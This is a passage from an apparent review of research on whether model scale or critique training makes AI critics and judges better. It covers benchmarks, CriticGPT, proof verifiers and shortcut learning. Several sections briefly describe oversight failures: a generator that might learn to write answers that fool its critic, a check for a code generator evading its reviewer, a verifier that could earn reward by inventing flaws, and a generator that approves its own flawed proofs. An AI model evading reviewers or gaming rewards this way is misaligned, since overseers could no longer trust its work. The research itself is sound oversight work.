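| Skywork-Critic-70B | Trained judge | 39.2% | 25.6% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | Prover | 36.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Prover | 13.7% | 9.4% |

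Claude Opus 4.5 leads the best trained judge by about 17 points on the pointwise test and about 15 on the pairwise test, as the scale view predicts. But Ulusan and colleagues also used Opus 4.5 to write the errors and the misleading comments. This may have made them easier for it to recognise, or harder, since models are often worse at judging their own work.

The result for Con-J-Qwen2-7B fits poorly with the scale view. This 7-billion-parameter judge beats several models of 70 billion parameters or more on the pointwise test, and Ulusan and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than scale. It keeps its lead without the Python pairs, which are easy for most trained judges, with a pointwise average of 42% against 34.5% for Selene-1-70B and 29.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. However, it got only 20% of the pairs with misleading comments right, while Qwen2.5-72B got 66%.

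Other small judges did much worse than Con-J. RISE-Judge-7B scored 18.9% on the pointwise test and Skywork-Critic-8B scored zero, so judge training alone does not guarantee a good result. Ulusan and colleagues did not test Con-J's base model, so it is unclear how much of its score came from training. The result still shows that other differences between models can matter more than a tenfold difference in parameters.

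The provers, which are trained to write Lean proofs and do it very well, were the weakest group of judges. This is evidence against the view that critique ability comes from knowing the subject. Ulusan and colleagues suggest that the provers never learned to detect errors because they were trained only on correct proofs.

At least some of the provers' failure has little to do with mathematics. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% of the time when it came second, so it nearly always picked the first proof. It may have lost the more general skill of comparing two texts as instructed because of its narrow training. The larger Gödel-Prover-V2-32B got the same pointwise score as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a general coding model of the same size.

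A critic may still need to know what is right, but the provers show that skill in the subject is not enough. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap between answering and critiquing in models that reason about sound. Models that answered better generally also found more errors in reasoning. However, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered fairly well but was a much weaker critic, and two small Gemma models were better critics than their answers would suggest.

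### Whether checking is easier than solving

For some problems, checking an answer takes much less knowledge than finding it, so a small critic could keep up with a larger generator. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Most answers that need a critic don't have such a simple test.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Every model learned to tell whether a proposed answer was right before it could produce the answer. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to recognise the answers faded more slowly than their ability to recall them.

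Leading commercial models showed the same order with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither give nor recognise the right answer for the least documented facts. They could recognise it but not give it for somewhat better documented facts, and could do both for well documented ones. A critic can therefore catch an error without being able to give the right answer, but the fact must have appeared often enough in its training data. Larger models also kept more of their ability to recognise facts after further training, which supports the case for scale.

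Training on more text doesn't fix every failure of this kind. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct. The new sentences included no statement that the old answer was now wrong. Real texts often omit this too, so a critic with broad knowledge may still approve outdated claims.

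Small critics can also help stronger models. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from weaker models improved stronger models' answers on reasoning and alignment tasks. Good critiques helped even when they had been written for a different answer to the same question. They may have worked by warning of common mistakes or suggesting a better approach, so the improvement does not show that the weaker critic had found the flaw in the stronger model's answer.

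*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* provides similar evidence. Revising with critiques from a model of only 0.6 billion parameters worked better than having no critic. When a 32-billion-parameter critic's critiques were correct, the smaller model's were usually not misleading, but they missed some of the errors. A generator that can repair its own work may need little more than a prompt to check it again, whereas a person relying on the critique needs the full list of errors.

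### JudgePanel

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both supports and challenges the case for general ability. It compares general models and trained judges on four tests of choosing the better of two answers. JudgeBench has hard questions with objectively correct answers, RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle errors and ignore style, and PPE measures agreement with human preferences in several languages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

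| Model | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 41.7 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Trained judge | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B | Trained judge | 63.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 41.7 |
| JudgePanel-14B | Trained judge | **74.5** | **91.3** | **87.5** | **45.6** |

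Apart from JudgePanel, no trained judge consistently beats the general models. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model that learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1, beats all the other trained judges on three tests and is less than a point behind the best of them on RewardBench. The two 70-billion-parameter judges have a clear advantage over Llama-3.3-70B only on RewardBench. Since these four models are the same size, the comparison favours general training in reasoning over judge training but doesn't test the effect of parameter count.

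JudgePanel-14B beats all of them with a fifth of the parameters. To train it, Qian and colleagues had several strong models evaluate pairs of chatbot answers, discuss their disagreements and reach a verdict. They kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human one, and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to write out such a discussion on its own. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and useful discussion.

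This training raised Qwen3-14B from 72.3% to 87.5% on RM-Bench, and raised Qwen3-32B from 74.5% to 89.2%. Training added about fifteen points at either size, while more than doubling the size added only about two. If scale means the number of parameters, this is strong evidence against scale mattering most, at least for choosing the better of two answers.

Someone who credits general ability can reply that 8,500 discussions of chatbot answers are too few to teach a model much about the world, so Qwen3-14B must already have contained most of the knowledge it needed, and training taught it to use that knowledge. Qian and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. Fine-tuning the same model on verdicts alone gave 76.3% on RM-Bench, adding a single model's reasoning gave 77.6%, and full panel discussions gave 83.8%. But this reply also weakens the claim that fine-tuning teaches only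 form, because the form JudgePanel learned is a procedure for examining answers from several sides, and using it made the verdicts more accurate.

Qian and colleagues' comparison includes none of the leading commercial models, so it doesn't show that a compact judge can match the best general models. A panel of larger models, with 260 billion parameters in total, scored 94.5% on RewardBench, about three points above JudgePanel-14B, and 46.3% on PPE, less than a point above it.

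## The case that both count: critique training at several model sizes

A third view is that pretraining gives a model the knowledge and reasoning ability it needs to recognise errors, and critique training teaches it to use them to do so. A larger model may then gain more from critique training because it has more knowledge and reasoning ability to use. If the effects of scale and critique training can be measured separately, they can also be compared by estimating how much larger a model without critique training would have to be to match one with it.

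In a hypothetical case, a small model catches 40% of flawed answers before critique training and a large one catches 50%. If training brings both models to 60%, it substitutes for scale. If it brings them to 60% and 70%, the benefits of training and scale add up. If it brings them to 50% and 70%, training helps the larger model more. Distinguishing these outcomes requires training critics at several sizes.

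### An early series of trained critics

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI took five pretrained models of varying ability and fine-tuned them to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. Paid labelers supplied the examples, working with more than 6,000 questions about some 2,000 stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles. Each model learned both tasks together, so it had the same knowledge when criticising as when summarising. Labelers then judged how helpful each model's critiques of its own summaries were.

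Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. Labelers found nothing to criticise in more than 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries. The larger models' critiques were still more helpful when Saunders and colleagues counted only summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw.

Saunders and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks with checkable answers, such as adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. They also didn't know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, since they had used only supervised fine-tuning. A generator trained with reinforcement learning might learn to write convincing answers faster than its critic learned to find the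 flaws in them.

All five models had critique training, so comparing them shows how scale affects a trained critic, but not how much training helps at each size. Saunders and colleagues also compared their best critic with a model that started from the same pretrained parameters but was trained only to follow instructions in general. The trained critic's critiques were helpful more often, although the instruction-following model did surprisingly well when prompted for critiques, and human critics did better than both.

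They also tested whether models can detect flaws that they don't put into words. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and they kept one based on the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether each was flawed. In a second version, the model criticised both answers, people rated the severity of the flaws it found, and the answer with the less serious flaws was kept. If the first method picks better answers, the model's judgements contain information that its critiques leave out.

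For summaries, the first method picked better answers, and its advantage stayed about the same at every model size. Greater size alone therefore didn't enable the models to explain everything they could detect, so training could still improve even large models. But the advantage depended on the task, and the critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension. A judgement can also rest on clues that aren't flaws, such as a writing style that the model associates with careless labelers.

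### Trained and untrained models side by side

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, trained critics without human critiques or a stronger teacher. Their method, SCRIT, starts from 452,000 mathematics problems and seven models' solutions to them. The model being trained as the critic, usually Qwen2.5-72B, critiques each solution while it can see a different, correct solution to the same problem. It goes through the steps, stops at the first error and writes a corrected solution. The same model then checks the correction and discards the critique if it finds anything wrong.

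About half of the critiques passed this check, and 170,000 of them became training examples. The model had seen the correct solution when it wrote these critiques but did not see it during training, so it had to learn to write them without that help. The weak point is the answer key, which other models had computed. When people checked 100 of its answers, about 85% were right.

The table shows the results in percent. "Correction" is how often the critic's corrected solution reached the right answer on the RealCritic tests. "Location" is an F1 score that also requires the critic to place the first error within one step of where people placed it.

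| Qwen2.5 model | Correction, untrained | Correction, trained | Location, untrained | Location, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | – | 41.7 | – | 12.5 |
| 7 billion | – | 51.2 | – | 29.9 |
| 32 billion | 53.9 | 56.5 | 35.8 | 41.5 |
| 72 billion | 53.0 | 58.3 | 37.8 | 45.1 |

The trained critics improve steeply with size, but Tang and colleagues give no untrained scores for the two smallest models, so all of that improvement could come from the base models. They do give untrained scores for the two larger models. Training added 2.6 points to the 32-billion-parameter model's correction score and 5.3 to the 72-billion-parameter model's, and it added 5.7 and 7.3 points to their location scores. The trained 32-billion-parameter critic also beat the untrained 72-billion-parameter model on both measures.

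This fits the idea that larger models gain more from training, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. If each model learned from its own critiques, as the method intends, the larger one may also have had better training examples. General ability still mattered a great deal. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that Tang and colleagues prompted but did not train, averaged 61.0% on correction and 58.9% on locating the error, where it was well ahead of the best of the trained critics.

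The amount of training data mattered more for locating errors than for correcting them. With 10,000 examples, the largest model made over 70% of its eventual gain in correction but only a third of its gain in location. The training also helped outside mathematics, raising the largest model's correction score from 52.8% to 61.4% on science questions with a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions.

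*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more complete comparison, testing judge models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters before and after training. All three started from Qwen3 models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. Each judge reads a mathematical proof, writes an analysis and decides whether the proof is correct. Training rewards only the final verdict.

The training set has 20,904 proofs, most of them written by four general models under varied instructions. The rest are mainly official solutions and deliberately worthless proofs. To label the model-written proofs without having people read them all, Yang and colleagues had three models give five verdicts on each proof and kept only those where all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 combinations of problem source, instructions and generator, and rejected 12 combinations in which they disagreed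 with the models too often. In the other 18, they agreed with the models 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took less than 100 hours, while labelling everything by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 or more.

Rewarding only the verdict made training unstable, partly because responses differ in length. Early in training, the judges tend to approve proofs, and approvals are shorter than rejections, which have to explain a flaw. If every response has the same total influence on training, each word in a short response counts for more, and the judges shift toward quick approvals. Giving every word equal influence instead lets long responses dominate, and the judges become long-winded.

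Yang and colleagues combined the two schemes. With G responses of lengths L₁ to L_G, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), each token in response i gets the weight

w_i = 0.6 × 1/(G × L_i) + 0.4 × 1/(L₁ + … + L_G).

For two responses of 100 and 900 tokens, the first scheme alone would split the influence 50:50, the second alone would split it 10:90, and the combination splits it 34:66. Another model read the judges' analyses and withheld the reward from garbled ones, even if the verdict was right. The settings were the same at all three sizes, which makes the gains easier to compare.

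The test set contains 238 proofs of 51 problems kept out of training, and two people labelled each proof. The last column of the table gives the share of the untrained model's errors that training removed.

| Parameters | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% | 76.8% | 5.2 points | 18% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 79.0% | 7.1 points | 25% |
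| 32 billion | 72.5% | 82.4% | 9.9 points | 36% |

Quadrupling the number of parameters added less than a point for untrained models but 5.6 points for trained ones. Testing only untrained models would therefore suggest that size hardly matters, and training only the smallest would understate what training can do. The trained 8-billion-parameter judge also beat the untrained 32-billion-parameter one, so training can substitute for some scale as well as increase its benefit.

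With 238 proofs, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 5 points, so this test alone can't rule out that the gain grew with model size partly by luck. But the gain also grew with size on two outside collections of proofs. The scores measure only verdicts. The smallest judge still missed many flawed proofs after training. Yang and colleagues' breakdown by type of error implies that training raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from about 44% to 57%, while it accepted about 90% of correct proofs before and after.

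The gain also depends on the training data. When Yang and colleagues left out the varied instructions for writing proofs, which also cut the data by two thirds, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 69.9%, lower than with no training. The gain from training doesn't always grow with model size, either. JudgePanel's two model sizes gained about equally, so the benefits of training and scale were additive in that case. One possible reason is that choosing the better of two chatbot answers takes less knowledge than checking an olympiad proof, so the smaller model already had most of the knowledge that training could help it use.

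### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The best-known attempt to express the effect of critique training as an equivalent increase in model scale concerns CriticGPT, the code critic OpenAI described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. OpenAI started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, and trained them with similar methods. The main intended difference was their training data.

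Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries, which made the bugs harder to spot. The contractors then ranked three model-written critiques of the code along with their own description. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the critic, as is usual in RLHF.

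The inserted bugs were essential. Raters agreed less often about critiques of unmodified code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse in automated tests, even at finding naturally occurring bugs. The quality of the inserted bugs also seems to matter. When Tang and colleagues had a model insert errors to train their own critic, the model mostly made simple arithmetic mistakes and mixed up variables. Training on these errors lowered the correction score to 49.0%, four points below the untrained model's.

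CriticGPT normally also uses a search over possible critiques. A critique consists of comments attached to quoted pieces of code. The search forces the critic to begin a comment, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and forces another comment onto each. Four rounds produce 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 candidates. The search then picks the critique with the highest value of

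reward score + bonus × number of comments.

A larger bonus produces longer critiques that find more bugs but also raise more false alarms. OpenAI can adjust this balance by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic.

On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time and to human critiques 62.8% of the time. According to OpenAI, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT came partly from making fewer trivial complaints and inventing fewer problems. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. Prompted ChatGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than they did, so much of the advantage over people existed before critique training. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did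 by itself.

### Pricing training in compute

OpenAI trained CriticGPT models of several sizes from the GPT-4 family and compared them with prompted ChatGPT models, leaving out the search. Contractors preferred the trained critics across the range of sizes, and the trained critics missed far fewer inserted bugs. Larger models also missed fewer. OpenAI extended the ChatGPT trend to estimate that a prompted model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT.

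*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of figure a compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, a researcher measures the performance of a model pretrained with compute C before and after an improvement such as fine-tuning, then estimates the pretraining compute C′ that an unimproved model would need to match the improved one. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

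The calculation for CriticGPT can be written in terms of two quantities. Let s be the number of percentage points by which the share of missed bugs falls with each tenfold increase in compute, and let d be the number of points that training removes at a fixed size. Scale alone removes d points after d/s tenfold increases, so

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(d/s).

A gain of 30 means that d/s is about 1.48, since 10^1.48 ≈ 30. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute removed 10 points, training would have removed about 15. Because d/s is an exponent, a small error in the slope changes the gain a lot. If the slope were 20% flatter, d/s would be about 1.85 and the gain about 70, and if it were 20% steeper, d/s would be about 1.23 and the gain about 17.

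The researchers call their extrapolation naive. It assumes that prompted models would keep improving at the same rate beyond the sizes they tested. ProofVerifier's results show that this kind of estimate can be badly wrong when untrained models barely improve with size. If every fourfold increase in parameters continued to add 0.9 points, an untrained model would need about 24 trillion parameters to match the trained 8-billion-parameter judge, or about 3,000 times as many. That estimate depends on a difference of less than a point between models tested on 238 proofs.

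A compute-equivalent gain also applies only to the task it was measured on. Davidson and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's InstructGPT training improved instruction following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900 times, but it brought no gain on many other language tests. Extra pretraining usually helps more broadly. However, fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, although that figure leaves out human labour. Collecting the data for CriticGPT took several months.

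The figure of 30 comes from a task that especially favoured CriticGPT, because the test bugs came from the same process as most of the training bugs. The bugs that contractors inserted were more severe and harder to find than those ChatGPT produced by itself. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without the search could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, leaving out a serious problem more often. It had become more cautious and learned to ignore kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Measured by comprehensiveness on naturally occurring bugs, the compute-equivalent gain would be less than 1.

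The search made CriticGPT more comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs too. It also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they still contained more false alarms than CriticGPT's best. The critique training therefore contributed something the search alone didn't.

The figure of 30 is, if anything, too low, because the production version of ChatGPT had received much more data and compute after pretraining than CriticGPT. For a fairer comparison, OpenAI trained another ChatGPT on a subset of the usual data for about as long as CriticGPT. CriticGPT without the search had higher precision and recall than this model on natural bugs. The evidence that critique data teaches criticism better than ordinary chat data is therefore fairly strong, but the factor of 30 is a rough estimate for one kind of bug.

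### CriticGPT on other tasks

OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

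The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the 24% counts only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a repeat rating of answers that no critic had selected. If CriticGPT had flagged a hypothetical 25% of all the answers, the confirmed problems would also amount to 6% of the total. A convincing critique may also have persuaded some contractors to lower a rating. The trial shows that a critic trained on code can find real problems in other kinds of answers, but not how much of this ability came from critique training, because OpenAI didn't run prompted ChatGPT on the same answers.

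On hard competition programming problems, an early GPT-4-sized critic didn't significantly help people choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find correct solutions, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs in the failed attempts. The researchers suspected that one critique used too little computation compared with the search for a solution. This fits the idea that training can't draw out an ability the model lacks, although they didn't try giving the critic much more computation.

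A related experiment suggests that a critic's skill involves more than giving a verdict. OpenAI trained classifiers to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code, and the classifiers improved smoothly with scale. But on the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Writing a critique can apparently bring out knowledge that giving only a verdict does not, so the advantage Saunders and colleagues found for verdicts on summaries doesn't hold everywhere.

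### Large developers train their critics too

Some developers of very large models still train them as critics, which suggests that general ability is not enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof verifier trained from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, one of the largest open models at the time. The paper reports that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

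Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs 0 if fundamentally flawed, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 1 if complete. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score. Apart from a check on format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematician's, so scoring a proof 0.5 when it deserved 0 earned half the reward. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but listing problems the proof didn't have.

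To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used expert-rated analyses to train a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems described in an analysis were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, also from 0 to 1, so a correct score with a poor explanation no longer received the full reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, so some of the increase may only reflect the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

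The trained verifier also helped produce new training data. For each new proof, it wrote several independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checked any problems they reported. The proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses giving that score. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

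In the same work, the ability to write proofs didn't make a model good at criticising them. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained the generator to assess its own proofs as well, weighting the proof at 76% of the reward and the assessment at 24%. Given a great deal of computation to write, check and revise proofs, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

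Shao and colleagues don't compare the verifier with its untrained base model or with smaller trained ones, so they don't show how much training added at this scale. More training isn't always effective, either. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved their verifiers' scores on proofs but didn't make them more precise on problems with a final answer. They conclude that current models often reward a solution's style or procedure even when the mathematics is wrong.

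OpenAI has also continued to train its largest models as critics. It gave GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max dedicated training in code review, which Trębacz and colleagues describe as building on CriticGPT. CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use because it couldn't explore a whole project or run the code.

In a human evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The trained reviewer's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. Access to the whole project accounts for only part of this difference. At this scale, training may help a model judge which problems are worth mentioning as much as it helps the model find more of them.

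The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so any improvement in general ability should help both. Trębacz and colleagues look for signs that the generator is learning to evade the reviewer by comparing how authors respond to comments on human-written code and on code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex. Authors alter the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two kinds of code may differ in other ways.

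## Whether a matching score shows matching skill

Two critics can get nearly the same score and still have very different strengths. Kong and colleagues had general models judge 91 proofs at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 58.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58.5. But GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of the valid proofs and properly rejected 64% of the invalid ones, while Gemini accepted 99% and properly rejected 41%. GPT-5.5 is clearly the better judge for someone looking for errors, but readers can't tell this from the overall scores alone.

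The case that training can replace scale rests largely on small trained critics matching the scores of large models, mostly for verdicts. A small critic with a matching score may have learned to find the same flaws, but it may also reach the right verdicts for the wrong reasons or rely on clues that exist only in the test data. If the score depends on a revised answer, the reviser may account for much of the improvement. The small model may also have been nearly as good before training.

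### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two judgments of the same pair of answers. Both correctly prefer answer A, so a test that checks only verdicts gives both full marks. But one identifies a conversion error in answer B, while the other calls B's wrong figure correct and prefers A mainly for its presentation.

VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests judge models, gives an idea of how common this is. Kong and colleagues score judges by the harmonic mean of two rates, which they call balanced F1. If a judge accepts a share a of the valid proofs and rejects a share r of the invalid ones, then

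balanced F1 = 2 × a × r / (a + r).

Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94.0% of the valid proofs and rejected 49.0% of the invalid ones, so its balanced F1 is 2 × 94.0 × 49.0 / (94.0 + 49.0) = 64.4. When a rejection also had to give the right reason and location, the share of invalid proofs it correctly rejected fell to 39.1% and its score fell to 55.2. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, applied this stricter standard by comparing each judgment with an expert's analysis, and it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

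The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of correct rejections that failed the stricter grading.

| Model | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons graded | Rejections with poor reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 76.0 | 64.9 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.1 | 65.1 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.9 | 58.5 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 55.2 | 20% |
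| gpt-oss-120b | 55.0 | 47.9 | 17% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 55.0 | 46.4 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 8% |

These are all prompted general models, so even large models without critique training can give poor reasons for right verdicts. GPT-5.5 loses 11.1 points when the reasons count, and the 35-billion-parameter Intern model loses 8.6. A small critic that ties with a large model on verdicts could therefore still tie when the reasons count. But the table can't confirm this because it contains no trained critics.

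Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found a clearer difference between larger and smaller models. They took experts' written reasons for preferring one answer to another and had GPT-5 split them into separate points. Each of 19 models then chose an answer and listed five reasons, and another model counted how many of the experts' points appeared in the list. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the preferred answer about as often as the stronger o3, but it recovered almost 50% fewer of the experts' points. Gemini 3 Flash also chose the preferred answer about as often as Gemini 3 Pro but recovered far fewer of the experts' points.

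In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly preferred the second set of advertisements. The o3 model cited the first set's failure to keep to the limit or name the product. The o3-mini model cited the second set's emojis and the heading that labelled its texts as under 100 characters, but didn't check their length. A small trained critic could reach the right verdicts in the same superficial way. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points, although the scoring gave no credit for valid reasons that the expert had left out.

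The best reply is that developers can also train judges to give good reasons. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for matching the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts, the share of points it recovered rose from 25% to 37%. Kong and colleagues compared similar rewards when training a judge from the Intern model. The judge rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs in a held-out set when rewarded for verdicts alone, and 72.1% when rewarded for reasons as well. Poor reasons may therefore come partly from the reward rather than from the model's size. The Open Proof Corpus judge, for instance, was rewarded only for its verdicts.

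A good written reason also doesn't prove that the model based its verdict on that reason. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judge models often changed their verdicts when researchers added superficial information, such as where an answer came from, but seldom mentioned that information in their explanations.

### Clues in the test data

A judge model trained on flawed data can learn the flaw instead of the task. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports a case of this among judges that read an AI agent's log and name the step where the agent went wrong. These judges return only a step number, without a critique.

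The data consisted of 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game. Each run has 30 steps, and the dataset's creators caused a mistake at one of them by inserting an extra instruction. The agent normally records its reasoning at each step, but when the creators resumed a run after the mistake, the later steps had no recorded reasoning. In 310 of the 311 runs, the faulty step was therefore the last one with any reasoning, and a program could find it without interpreting the text.

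Xu and Gao fine-tuned two models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on the correct step numbers. They trained each model twice and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. All four versions found at least 99.7% of the errors, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. On this score alone, the small models would seem far better at debugging than a much more capable general model.

To test this, Xu and Gao had DeepSeek V4 Pro write a sentence of plausible reasoning for every step after the mistake. They left the agent's actions, the game's responses and the original reasoning unchanged, so the mistake stayed at the same step. The reasoning now ran to the end of the log, so the mistake could no longer be located by where the reasoning stopped.

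| Judge | Original logs | Logs with added reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 0.6–2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% | 64.0–68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, and the others lost at most 9. The wording of the added sentences could have caused these losses, so Xu and Gao also tested a simple word-based classifier that reads each step separately and can't tell where the reasoning stops. It lost 9 points, so the wording explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses. In another check, adding a stock sentence after the mistake lowered these judges' scores by 1 to 59 points, but adding it before the mistake did not lower the scores of the two judges tested this way.

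The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge still beat GPT-4.1 on the altered logs, and beat its untrained version by 17 to 22 points, so training may have taught it something about finding mistakes as well as the clue. However, the word-based classifier still found 91% of the mistakes in the altered logs, because the inserted mistakes also tend to have telltale wording, and the fine-tuned judge may have relied on that wording too. Rewording the faulty steps didn't lower the judge's score, but it barely lowered the classifier's either, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

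Xu and Gao found a related problem in AFTraj, a collection that mixes inserted mistakes with mistakes agents made themselves. The table gives the share of mistakes each method located.

| Method | Inserted | Natural | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier that sees only the words of the current step | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Trained classifier using Qwen3-8B's internal states | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
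| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The word classifier ties exactly with GPT-4.1 overall, yet it finds far fewer of the natural mistakes. The other trained classifier edges ahead of DeepSeek only because about two thirds of the test mistakes are inserted. If w is the share of inserted mistakes, its lead in points is

13.89 × w − 23.64 × (1 − w),

which is zero when w is 63.0%. In the actual test w is 66.3%. With a few more natural mistakes, DeepSeek would have won.

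Neither trained method is a critic, and part of the gap may come from subject matter, since all the coding errors were inserted and most of the natural errors came from other agent tasks. But many critics also learn from inserted errors, as CriticGPT did, so a matching score on inserted errors should be checked with a second test on natural ones.

Sometimes the choice of measure produces the tie. Xu and Gao also tested GPT-4.1 on 600 conversations in which it had to name all the agents at fault. Blaming every agent scored an F1 of 49.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But that strategy named exactly the right agents in only 1.5% of the conversations, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

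Large general models have their own biases, which matter when they grade critiques. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other formatted with markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

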